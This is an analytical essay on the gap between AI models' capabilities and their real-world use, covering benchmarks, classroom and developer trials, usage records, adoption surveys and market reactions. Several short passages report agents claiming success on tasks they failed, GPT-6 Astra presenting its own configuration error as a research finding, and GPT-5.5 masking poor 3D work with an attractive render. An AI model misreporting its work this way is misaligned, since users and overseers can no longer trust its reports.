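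The Center found that projects that took professionals longer were no harder for the models, which doesn't fit the calculation. Success rates even rose slightly with length. The models couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they could finish in minutes some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours. Length probably matters most when tasks are otherwise similar, as in programming. Across a whole economy, it's a poor guide to which jobs an agent will be able to do next.

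Pass rates also depend on who does the grading. The Center built an automated judge, an AI agent that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. It adjusted the judge until its pass rate on older models matched the human rate of 3.3%, then tried it on two newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, though.

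One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client wanted images of a redesigned bathroom made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it handed in was crude and misshapen. A judge would have to open the model in design software to notice, and AI agents were still bad at operating such software. Anyone who relied on the automated judge would have concluded that the overhang was large, when in fact most of the work was bad.

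Ordinary users face the same problem when an agent says it has finished. In one analysis of failed AutomationBench tasks, an Opus model had reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and a Gemini model in 91%, according to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. These were older models, and newer ones fail less often. Still, an agent that fails without saying so makes more work for its user than one that reports its failures, because the user has to check the successes as well.

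### The jobs at one research organisation

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested models on the work of its own staff. In an early, informal attempt, the researcher Anson Ho tried to get agents to do three parts of his job, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. The agents failed at all three.

The larger test of October 2026 used six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace, its own Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help. These conditions were harsher than those in most workplaces, where a new employee would show someone a draft.

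Hong and colleagues scored the models' work against the requirements they would set for a human employee, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. They warn against reading this score as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the requirements the models met may have been the easier ones. For instance, the models were good at producing research ideas but worse at turning them into experiments that somebody could run.

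In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A manager would have to know the subject well to catch this mistake, and might not save much time by delegating the work.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, so an employer choosing between them by that score would have missed a large difference in how much repair their work needed.

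The complete failure is weaker evidence of the models' limits than it seems, though. Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers remove tasks from a test once models can do them, the models will keep failing at what is left, however much of the job they have taken over. Two Claude models also did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre, which would be good enough for organisations that hire contractors for such work.

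The sample is also small and unusual. Epoch's staff do research that depends heavily on judgement, and few employers need an 11-part test of that kind of work. Still, the result is hard to explain by poor products or slow management, because Epoch's staff know AI unusually well and gave the models the access a colleague would have, and the work still needed fixing. On this kind of work, most of the gap between benchmark scores and practical value in late 2026 came from the models themselves.

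### The same model in a different harness

The most direct way to measure how much a product holds a model back is to run the same model in two harnesses. Mazeika and colleagues did this with GPT-5 in 2025. In the first harness it worked by typing commands, and in the second it could also operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. It passed on 1.7% of projects in the first and 0.8% in the second, a difference of only two projects (four versus two). When judges compared agents' work in pairs, GPT-5 got nearly the same rating in both harnesses. The comparison shows only that giving a model more tools doesn't help if it can't use them well.

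By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety had moved to much stronger harnesses. It ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, with a full desktop computer, more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a critic, a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client might and sent it back for changes. The Center says the critic improved results because agents rarely check their own work closely, but it doesn't report scores without the critic.

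This makes it difficult to divide the rise since 2025 between models and harnesses. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are easier to compare because both ran in Claude Code with the same critic. Fable 5 succeeded on nearly twice as many projects. Its budget was three times as large ($150 against $50), but each token cost twice as much, so it could use at most one and a half times as many tokens. The Center had also set both budgets so that few projects would reach them. Most of the difference in results therefore seems to come from the model itself.

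An AI critic can help only as far as it can recognise bad work. Hong found in November that models preferred their own output to better work by people, and that the automated judge's scores had been far too generous. Harnesses that use AI to check AI may therefore improve suddenly when a new model is a better judge. Until then, a firm probably gets more from a critic that checks for missing files than from one that judges matters of taste.

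Anthropic's tests with games suggest that better models can gain more from the same tools. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic reported that keeping notes in files improved the model's play in Slay the Spire, a strategy card game, three times as much as it had improved Opus 4.8's. Tools became less important in Pokémon FireRed, which earlier Claude models had needed elaborate helper software to play. Fable 5 finished the game using only the images on the screen.

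Both results make a product overhang harder to measure. A firm may add memory to an agent, see little benefit and give up, although the same memory would be valuable with the next model. Another may spend a year building software that the next model makes unnecessary. Games are also an easier setting than most work, because the rules are clear and the player can see when it has lost.

The Center ran each model in the strongest harness available, with a budget that few subscribers would spend on one task. Its results therefore don't show how Fable 5 would do in everyday use, such as in a chat window with an impatient user. The difference between its performance in the two settings would be a direct estimate of the overhang for this kind of work, and it could be large.

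### AI tutors in classrooms

Schools are a good place to study what AI products deliver because researchers can offer a tool to some classes or students at random and compare test scores or grades. Three trials reported in 2026 had very different results.

In Sierra Leone, teachers led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) found that maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils there typically gain in a year, and that stronger pupils gained the most. If scores follow a bell curve, the average gain moves a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

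In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, pupils used Khan Academy's online lessons, some with an AI tutor and some without. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found small gains of about the same size in both groups. Pupils with access to the tutor seldom used it.

The third trial covered 30 instructors at a US university. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations in comparisons between sections of the same course. That would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

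The trials involved different tutors, ages, subjects and countries, so they can't show that having a teacher lead the lessons caused the success in Sierra Leone. Pupils there may also have had fewer other sources of help. The Tennessee result is easier to interpret. Pupils can't learn from a tutor they don't open, so a more capable model in the same product would probably have changed little. If the tutor would have helped the pupils who used it, this is an overhang in the strict sense.

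At the university, more access made things worse, perhaps because students let the tutor do work that they needed to practise themselves. A school can adopt a capable model quickly and end up with students who know less, yet most discussion of the overhang treats additional use as a benefit that people are missing.

### Software developers with and without AI

AI seems to have spread furthest in programming, where an early trial produced a surprising result. Between February and June 2025, METR studied 16 experienced developers working on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether the developers could use AI on each task. When allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

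Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, so a survey alone would have shown a productivity gain. The result was less general than many headlines suggested, since the developers were experts on large, mature projects, where AI had least to offer. The confidence interval also only just excludes no effect.

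METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, and new developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up by then, and by more than these estimates, but considers the data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

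The trial had trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do a randomly chosen half of their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some. Among those who joined, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Another developer said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. A trial would find the largest benefit on tasks like these.

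Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long any one task had taken, because they did other work while they waited. Some developers had also switched to tasks that suited AI. An hour saved on a task that nobody would have bothered with before is worth less than an hour saved on an important one.

All such trials also become outdated. METR's second set of results came out in February 2026 and covered tools from late 2025. By the end of 2026, Anthropic had released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The 19% estimate is now useful mainly as history and as a reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

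Even a trial with current models and developers who followed every instruction would compare one task done with AI to a similar task done without it, while the team, its customers and its competitors carried on as before. It couldn't measure the effect of a firm reorganising itself around agents, or of prices falling because every competitor had done the same. A trial of the first electric motors in factories would also have missed the large gains, because those came only after owners rebuilt the factories.

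## What usage records and surveys show about the gap

Tests like Epoch's measure how much of a job a model can do under the best conditions, not how much people ask it to do. AI companies' own records are the most detailed evidence of how customers use models, but they don't show what customers gain. Surveys and economic statistics come closer to measuring that gain, but in much less detail.

### ChatGPT's heaviest users

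In its January 2026 report, OpenAI compared subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan, by how many reasoning tokens they used. These tokens are the text a model writes for itself while working out an answer. A subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median subscriber and almost three times as many per message, which implies roughly two and a half times as many messages. OpenAI's own employees used 15 times as many tokens as the median subscriber and more than five times as many per message. That implies at most about three times as many messages, so the employees seem to stand out mainly for asking harder questions.

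The comparison with employees is probably more informative, because employees know what the models can do. It also leaves out Codex, where OpenAI's engineers do much of their work. But these employees build AI for a living, and someone in another job, such as a dentist, might gain little from using it as they do.

Nearly every product has customers who use it several times as much as the median customer, whether or not the median customer is missing anything. Someone who wants a recipe, for example, doesn't need much reasoning. The ratio also can't show whether overall use is growing, since it would stay at seven if everybody doubled their use. And because ChatGPT now switches to longer reasoning automatically, OpenAI could change the ratio by adjusting when it switches, even if people's requests stayed the same.

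Some employees at companies that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise have never used some of its tools, which is a plainer sign of unused ability. Among employees who used it in a given month, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. Those tools came with the subscription and needed no new computer systems. Still, 86% had used reasoning at least once.

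OpenAI's country comparison is harder to interpret. Across more than 70 countries, subscribers in the leading ones used three times as much reasoning per person as those in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages, ahead of many richer countries. Osborne takes this to mean that income alone doesn't drive the gap. A likelier reason for the ranking is that $20 a month is a lot of money in Pakistan, so only the keenest users subscribe. OpenAI mentions this problem in its notes on method. It reports a much smaller difference within the European Union, where the top member state was about 40% above the bottom one.

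### Tasks Claude could speed up and tasks it does

Anthropic gets closer to measuring unused ability because it compares use with an estimate of what is possible, rather than with other customers' use. For its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, it sorts a sample of conversations by the work task they resemble. In a 2026 study of the labour market, Anthropic compared these records with ratings that Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues published in 2023. Eloundou's team scored a task 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

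Anthropic counts such a task as covered if enough work-related requests for it appear in Claude's traffic. It gets full weight if Claude does it with little human input and half weight if a person works on it with Claude. Anthropic then averages these weights across the tasks in each occupation, in proportion to the working time each task takes.

For computer and mathematical jobs, the theoretical score is 94% and the observed one 33%. The unused share of what is possible is then

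(94 − 33) / 94 = 65%

Out of 100 hours of such work, a model could speed up 94 and Claude covers 33, which leaves 61 hours that a model could speed up but Claude doesn't cover. If a model halved the time that work takes, it would free about 30 hours.

Some corrections make the gap smaller. Because of the half weight, 33 covered hours could stand for as many as 66 in which people use Claude in some way, leaving 28 hours, or 30% of what is possible. Anthropic also can't see what people do with ChatGPT or Gemini. Other corrections make the gap larger. A task counts as covered once enough requests for it turn up, even if most people in the occupation still do it by hand, so AI may do far less than 33% of this work. The ratings also describe language models as they were in early 2023, so they leave out anything that only newer models can do.

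The assumption that AI halves working time matters at least as much. Returning developers in METR's second trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and that estimate was weak. At 18%, the 61 unused hours would free 11 hours instead of 30. Newer models may well do better, but the same logs can support either a huge overhang or a modest one, depending on the assumed time saving.

Some of the remaining tasks may also be out of reach for reasons unrelated to the model. Eloundou and her colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully feasible, yet Anthropic had never seen Claude do it. A pharmacy would first have to meet legal requirements and connect the model to its own software.

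Use also varies widely by occupation. Computer programmers have 75% coverage, the highest of any occupation, while 30% of US workers have none, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. If use did jump, it would probably do so in office work long before jobs like these.

Anthropic's later records give some support to the idea of a product overhang. For its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) rated how much each conversation left to Claude's judgement, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in the chat window or Cowork. Among conversations with Sonnet alone, a mid-range model, the difference was 0.26 points. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but only one prompt in Claude Code. People who choose Claude Code may be more willing to delegate,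 so the product may not explain the whole difference.

Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and linked their answers to their usage. Respondents said AI could do more of their work than was recorded in the logs for their occupations, but less than the theoretical ratings. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. The sample is far from typical, since about 30% of respondents were computer and mathematical workers, who make up 4% of US employment, and only 12% of respondents were women. Anthropic also excluded the lightest users, those with fewer than five sessions in the period.

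These records show only a rough trend. By mid-2026, use of Claude increasingly consisted of long tasks that it carried out as an agent, whereas a year earlier most use was conversational. Precise comparisons are difficult because Anthropic keeps changing its methods. For the March report, Anthropic (2026) used a sample from one week in February, but by June it was sampling conversations every day and classifying them by what they produced.

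### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, asking whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In late 2023, fewer than 5% said yes. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's tabulation of the results, puts the share at 17.3% in mid-November 2025, 24.6% in early October 2026 and 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November. Health care was slightly above the average.

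The bureau has changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI "in producing goods or services". It then broadened the question to any business function, which immediately raised the figures. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this used to be called AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, wondered whether the new name would affect the answers. The share went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%, so any effect seems to have been small.

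While the survey question stayed the same, adoption sped up. The share of firms using AI rose by 2.2 points in the 24 weeks to early May and by 5.1 points in the next 22. It never changed by more than 1.5 points between consecutive surveys, even around the launch of Fable 5 in June. Adoption also grew somewhat faster than firms had expected. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of firms surveyed from December to early May expected to be using AI within six months.

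This survey would probably miss the most important kind of sudden change. A firm where one person asked a chatbot to polish a letter gives the same answer as a firm that runs hundreds of agents. If most firms that use AI moved from the first kind of use to the second within a few months, the share of firms reporting AI use would not change.

Other surveys give far higher figures, mostly because they cover different firms. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compared the Census figures with a McKinsey survey and with payment records from Ramp, a spending-management company. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) described the Ramp result as more than half of "all businesses", but the records cover only Ramp's customers.

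| Who is in the sample | What counts as using AI | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms with employees | Any use in the last two weeks | To 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |
| US firms with 250 or more employees | Any use in the last two weeks | Average of six surveys to 4 October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Ramp's US customers | A payment for an AI product that month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | An executive says the firm actively uses AI | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
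| McKinsey's respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, while the typical firm in the Census survey is very small. This difference in size affects how widespread AI use appears. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms employed 32% of workers.

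Workers report even more use. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a November 2025 survey in which about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. If the two surveys are comparable, at least 9% of workers were using AI at firms that told the Census Bureau they didn't use it. Some of these workers may not have told their managers, which would make it hard for their firms to reorganise around the technology.

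The four-country figure in the table comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives and the best international source on how heavy this use is. More than two-thirds regularly used AI, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The fieldwork ended in January 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, so the survey predates that year's strongest models.

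Consumers seem to have stayed with the well-known products. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites Epoch AI polling from March 2026, which found that fewer than 6% of AI users use open models. The true share could be higher, because people may not know that an app they use is built on an open model.

### Investment, productivity and jobs

So far, AI appears in the national accounts mainly as investment. By late 2026, Americans were spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate the effect on GDP and unemployment. Spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 point of that went on imported equipment, which does not add to US output. The investment had therefore raised GDP by only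 about 0.3%. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, the boom had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

None of this measures how much people use AI. Companies build data centres for the customers they expect, so investment can grow quickly while use stays low. Furman, an economist, left productivity gains out of the estimate because he finds the signs of them "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve also think the effect on productivity is small so far, and that the recent pickup in US productivity growth probably has older causes. Productivity statistics could easily miss gains at this stage, for the reasons behind the J-curve.

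If the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, the model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year, with no recession. But people in these simulations form their expectations from past data, so the model leaves out investors and employers who act early on what they think AI will soon do.

The employment figures also show little change. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports results from two rounds of a Census question about how AI had affected a firm's total employment in the previous six months.

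| Answer | December 2023 to February 2024 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI increased employment | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| AI decreased employment | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

The share of firms using AI roughly doubled between the two rounds, yet slightly fewer firms reported an effect on employment. The question measures such effects only roughly. In the first round, 5.4% of firms reported one, although only about 5% said they used AI. Some may have used it for purposes other than producing goods and services, which the bureau didn't ask about then, and others may have answered carelessly. A firm that cut 5,000 jobs also counts the same as one that cut a single job.

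Anthropic's labour-market study, which covers workers instead of firms, found that unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI has risen slightly since ChatGPT appeared compared with workers who aren't exposed, but the difference is indistinguishable from zero. Anthropic estimates that it could detect a difference of around one percentage point, so AI could have put somewhat fewer than one in a hundred of the exposed workers out of a job undetected.

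Young people may be an exception. In the most exposed occupations, the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs was 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, while older workers saw no such decline. The result is barely statistically significant, and some of these young people may have stayed in an existing job or returned to education. But it agrees with a 2025 analysis of payroll data by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which found that employment in exposed occupations had fallen by 6% to 16% in the same age group, mostly because firms hired less.

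This is consistent with employers responding to AI by not replacing people who leave. It is also roughly consistent with technology firms hiring too many people during the pandemic and then stopping, so AI's share of the decline is uncertain.

### Untapped potential as a sales argument

heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that when OpenAI's January report says people use too little of its product, OpenAI is also saying that they should buy more, and that it doesn't address this interest. The article also criticises OpenAI for treating heavy use of reasoning as if it were productivity. OpenAI supports that link with a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But workers whose jobs suit AI would both use it more and save more time, and METR's developers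 badly misjudged their own time savings.

Researchers with no product to sell also report that use is light. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), who surveyed US executives for the Atlanta and Richmond Feds, call adoption "widespread but shallow". Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and Yotzov and colleagues' figure of ninety minutes a week suggests the same.

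Independent evidence supports the further claim, that heavier use would bring large gains, much less strongly. Baslandze and colleagues report that measured gains lag the improvements executives perceive. In the McKinsey survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with some increase in operating profit, but these are self-reports, with no estimate of what profits would have been without AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found "zero financial payoff" outside the big technology companies.

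OpenAI could reasonably argue that firms in most industries have seen no payoff because they have barely used the technology. That explanation works less well for programming, where use is already heavy and an eightfold rise in lines of code came with only 30% more releases. Kevin Scott of Microsoft agrees that the models can do more than people use them for, but he warned in his June talk that a lot of AI activity isn't necessarily valuable, according to Microsoft.

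Disagreement is widest over AI's future effects. In its January statement on the overhang, OpenAI said it expected AI to enable double-digit GDP growth. The executives in the four-country survey expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by a total of 1.4% over three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. Changes that slow would be hard to distinguish from ordinary economic fluctuations.

Firms have a mixed record of predicting even their own use of AI. In the third quarter of 2023, US businesses expected the share using it to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. By late 2025 their forecasts were accurate to within about a point, according to TechInformed's account of a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. Those forecasts covered only whether firms would be using AI at all six months later. Predicting how it will affect output in three years is much harder,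 particularly for executives who use it an average of ninety minutes a week.

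## Past cases in which a product or a price changed things quickly

Several individual occupations and markets appear to have changed suddenly since 2022, in ways that adoption surveys could easily miss. In most of these cases, much of the underlying ability had existed for months before people noticed something new.

People can feel a change in at least three ways: the public may start paying attention to a technology, investors may change what they will pay for companies, or people may work differently. Attention and share prices can jump in a day and fall back within months. Changes in work are usually slower, but they are better evidence of whether people are getting more out of the models.

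### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT online on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. According to OpenAI (2022), it built the chatbot from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way as InstructGPT, an earlier model that followed written instructions. People wrote and ranked sample answers, and OpenAI used these to train the model to give the kind of answers they preferred. ChatGPT's samples included conversations, so it could answer follow-up questions.

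Before ChatGPT launched, developers could already use much the same technology through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. In Heaven's oral history, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, OpenAI researcher Jan Leike says the same basic models had been available for almost a year. His colleague John Schulman thought the main gain was that ordinary people could now use them.

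OpenAI's staff didn't expect much from ChatGPT. "It couldn't even do arithmetic," the researcher Liam Fedus recalled in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). An earlier chatbot demonstration at a Microsoft conference had drawn almost no interest. Some employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted by Willison (2023), but it had a million users within five days.

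OpenAI released text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model, the same week as ChatGPT, and VentureBeat covered them together. Few people outside the industry have heard of text-davinci-003. The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT was free and trained for conversation, while text-davinci-003 was meant for developers. But both came from the same model family, so better underlying technology can explain little of the difference in reception.

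Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said he had expected a customer to build a chatbot on the API before OpenAI did. But OpenAI had long restricted the chatbots that developers could build, so it may have caused part of the gap between what its models could do and what products delivered.

Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* compared ChatGPT's launch with those of Netscape's web browser and Apple's iPod, which also brought existing technology to a mass public. Second Thoughts similarly argues that the web spread suddenly in the 1990s because offices and homes already had computers, many with modems, and the telephone network already connected them. ChatGPT needed even less preparation, since anyone with a browser could open it.

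ChatGPT's early users mostly stayed, or others replaced them. *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), an anniversary article from the Chinese technology publication 极客公园, uses OpenAI's announcements to trace the growth. ChatGPT passed 100 million users in its first two months. It had 100 million *weekly* users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025, 800 million that October and 1.2 billion by autumn 2026. Weekly use is a stricter measure, so the first two figures aren't directly comparable, but growth seems to have been much slower for most of 2023 than in the first two months.

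Work changed far more slowly than attention grew. A year after the launch, fewer than 5% of US firms reported using AI, so few can have reorganised their work around it.

### DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that matched or beat OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. OpenAI already sold o1, so the ability was a few months old, but anyone could download R1 or use it in a free app, and DeepSeek seemed to have built it for very little money.

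R1's low reported cost did much to alarm investors. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, reported DeepSeek's figure of under $6 million, 3% to 5% of what OpenAI had reportedly spent on o1. But DeepSeek had published that figure in December for V3, the model R1 was built on. It covered only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments.

Share prices hardly moved for several days after the release of DeepSeek R1. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) dates the main fall to between 24 and 27 January, after download figures and outside analyses had circulated. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, reducing its market value by about $600 billion. Investors also sold shares in the companies they had expected to power the data centres. By mid-afternoon, Constellation Energy was down 20% and Vistra was down more than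 25%.

By that Monday, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US store. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) treats the day as the peak of public attention, though it takes the date from app rankings, share prices and press coverage, not from its own data on Bluesky posts. The model, its weights and its price had been public for a week. Investors and the public reacted once enough people had tried the model or read about it.

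Some investors saw cheap AI as good news. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) found that US firms highly exposed to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to less exposed firms. The effect was stronger for firms that were short of money or worried about keeping their information private. Both kinds of firm have good reason to want a free model they can run themselves. The same release made chips look less scarce and AI cheaper to adopt, so it could hurt some tech shares and help others.

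OpenAI cut its prices twice within days and released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes o3-mini as a response to R1. But OpenAI had already announced the model in December, so DeepSeek can at most have sped up its release.

The fear about chips proved badly wrong. By spring 2026 chips were scarce, and the rent for four-year-old Nvidia H100s had begun to rise sharply, according to Second Thoughts. Evidence that R1 changed how people worked is much harder to find. McKenna quoted Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, who predicted that no major US company would build its AI systems on DeepSeek. Ives, one of Wall Street's best-known technology optimists, was also advising people to buy the shares that had just fallen.

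Something similar happened when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* finds that investors responded immediately this time, without waiting for the weights, which Moonshot published eleven days later, but Nvidia fell only 4.6%. Both percentages are raw price changes, so they include the effects of anything else that happened on those days. Investors may have learned from 2025 that a cheap Chinese model needn't reduce demand for chips, or K3 may have surprised them less.

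### Coding agents in the winter of 2025–26

Anthropic introduced Claude Code on 24 February 2025. For most of that year Willison, who tests nearly every new model, didn't use it as an everyday tool because he had to correct it too often. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November, was the first model he had used in Claude Code that generally got things right by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models brought a similar improvement to its coding agent, Codex, that month. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, recalls that he and many others spent the December holidays trying out the agents and were ready to use them for real work by January.

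Programmers describe the change in similar terms. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, wrote in February that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) recalls writing a last line of code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming, without realising it was the last.

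This is almost the reverse of what happened with ChatGPT in 2022, when the model existed before anyone had built a popular product for it. In 2025 the product existed for nine months before a model could make it reliable, so this case is weaker evidence of a capability overhang than it first appears. *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) explains that the new models were only incremental improvements, but with the existing harnesses they crossed an "invisible line" from often making mistakes to being dependable enough for daily use. Small gains in reliability can have this effect when a task has many steps.

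Several other things changed around the same time. Opus 4.5 cost a third as much per token as the previous Opus, programmers had time off to experiment, and Cowork followed in January. It is hard to say how much each contributed. Still, two companies' agents became useful in the same month, which suggests that better models mattered more than any one firm's product or price.

This time work did change, at least for individual programmers. Willison also mentions stories of companies surprised by how much their staff were spending on AI, which suggests that people were using the tools and not just talking about them. 极客公园 reports that by autumn 2026, ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for office work and programming, together had more than 35 million weekly users. That equals only about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

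The effect on finished software was smaller. In the research that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, releases rose far less than lines of code, so it is doubtful that programmers' output jumped as abruptly as their habits did. The people who described the winter most vividly were also experienced programmers who enjoy new tools and could choose how to work. For a developer at a bank with an old, complicated system, work may have changed much less that December.

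### The fall in software company shares

On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins that adapted Cowork to legal work, sales, marketing and data analysis. The following Tuesday, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by nearly 18%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). LegalZoom, which sells legal services online, lost 19.7%. RELX, the British owner of LexisNexis, fell 14% and was heading for its biggest one-day drop since 1988.

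ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* reports that the S&P 500 software and services index lost $830 billion over six consecutive days. Anthropic's plug-ins were a small product to cause a fall of that size, so it seems more plausible that investors were already worried and the plug-ins gave them a reason to sell. Thomson Reuters' shares had dropped about 22% in 2025, and RELX's had been falling since the previous February. By the end of January, investors had also seen what coding agents could do, which fed the fears behind the "SaaSpocalypse".

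Some of that Tuesday's losses probably had little to do with Anthropic. Shares in the advertising group Publicis fell by over 9% after it published its own results, but reports listed the fall alongside those of the legal publishers. Most of the hardest-hit companies recovered part of their losses on Wednesday. *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (Zahn, 2026) shows that analysts disagreed about whether the plug-ins threatened big software suppliers. Ives, who had dismissed the DeepSeek panic a year earlier, didn't expect large firms to leave their suppliers, because thousands of their employees were used to working with the existing products.

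The software index fell more than 26% from late January to its low in April, according to *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026). Recovering that loss required a 35% rise, which the index had achieved by early October, when it was up 5% on the year and at its highest since November 2025. Analysts had raised their forecast of the sector's earnings growth for 2026 from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6%.

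Shares in cybersecurity companies swung even further. They fell in February after Anthropic announced a tool that finds and fixes security flaws, but by October those of CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks had more than doubled since the start of the year. Companies worried about AI-assisted attacks were spending heavily on defence.

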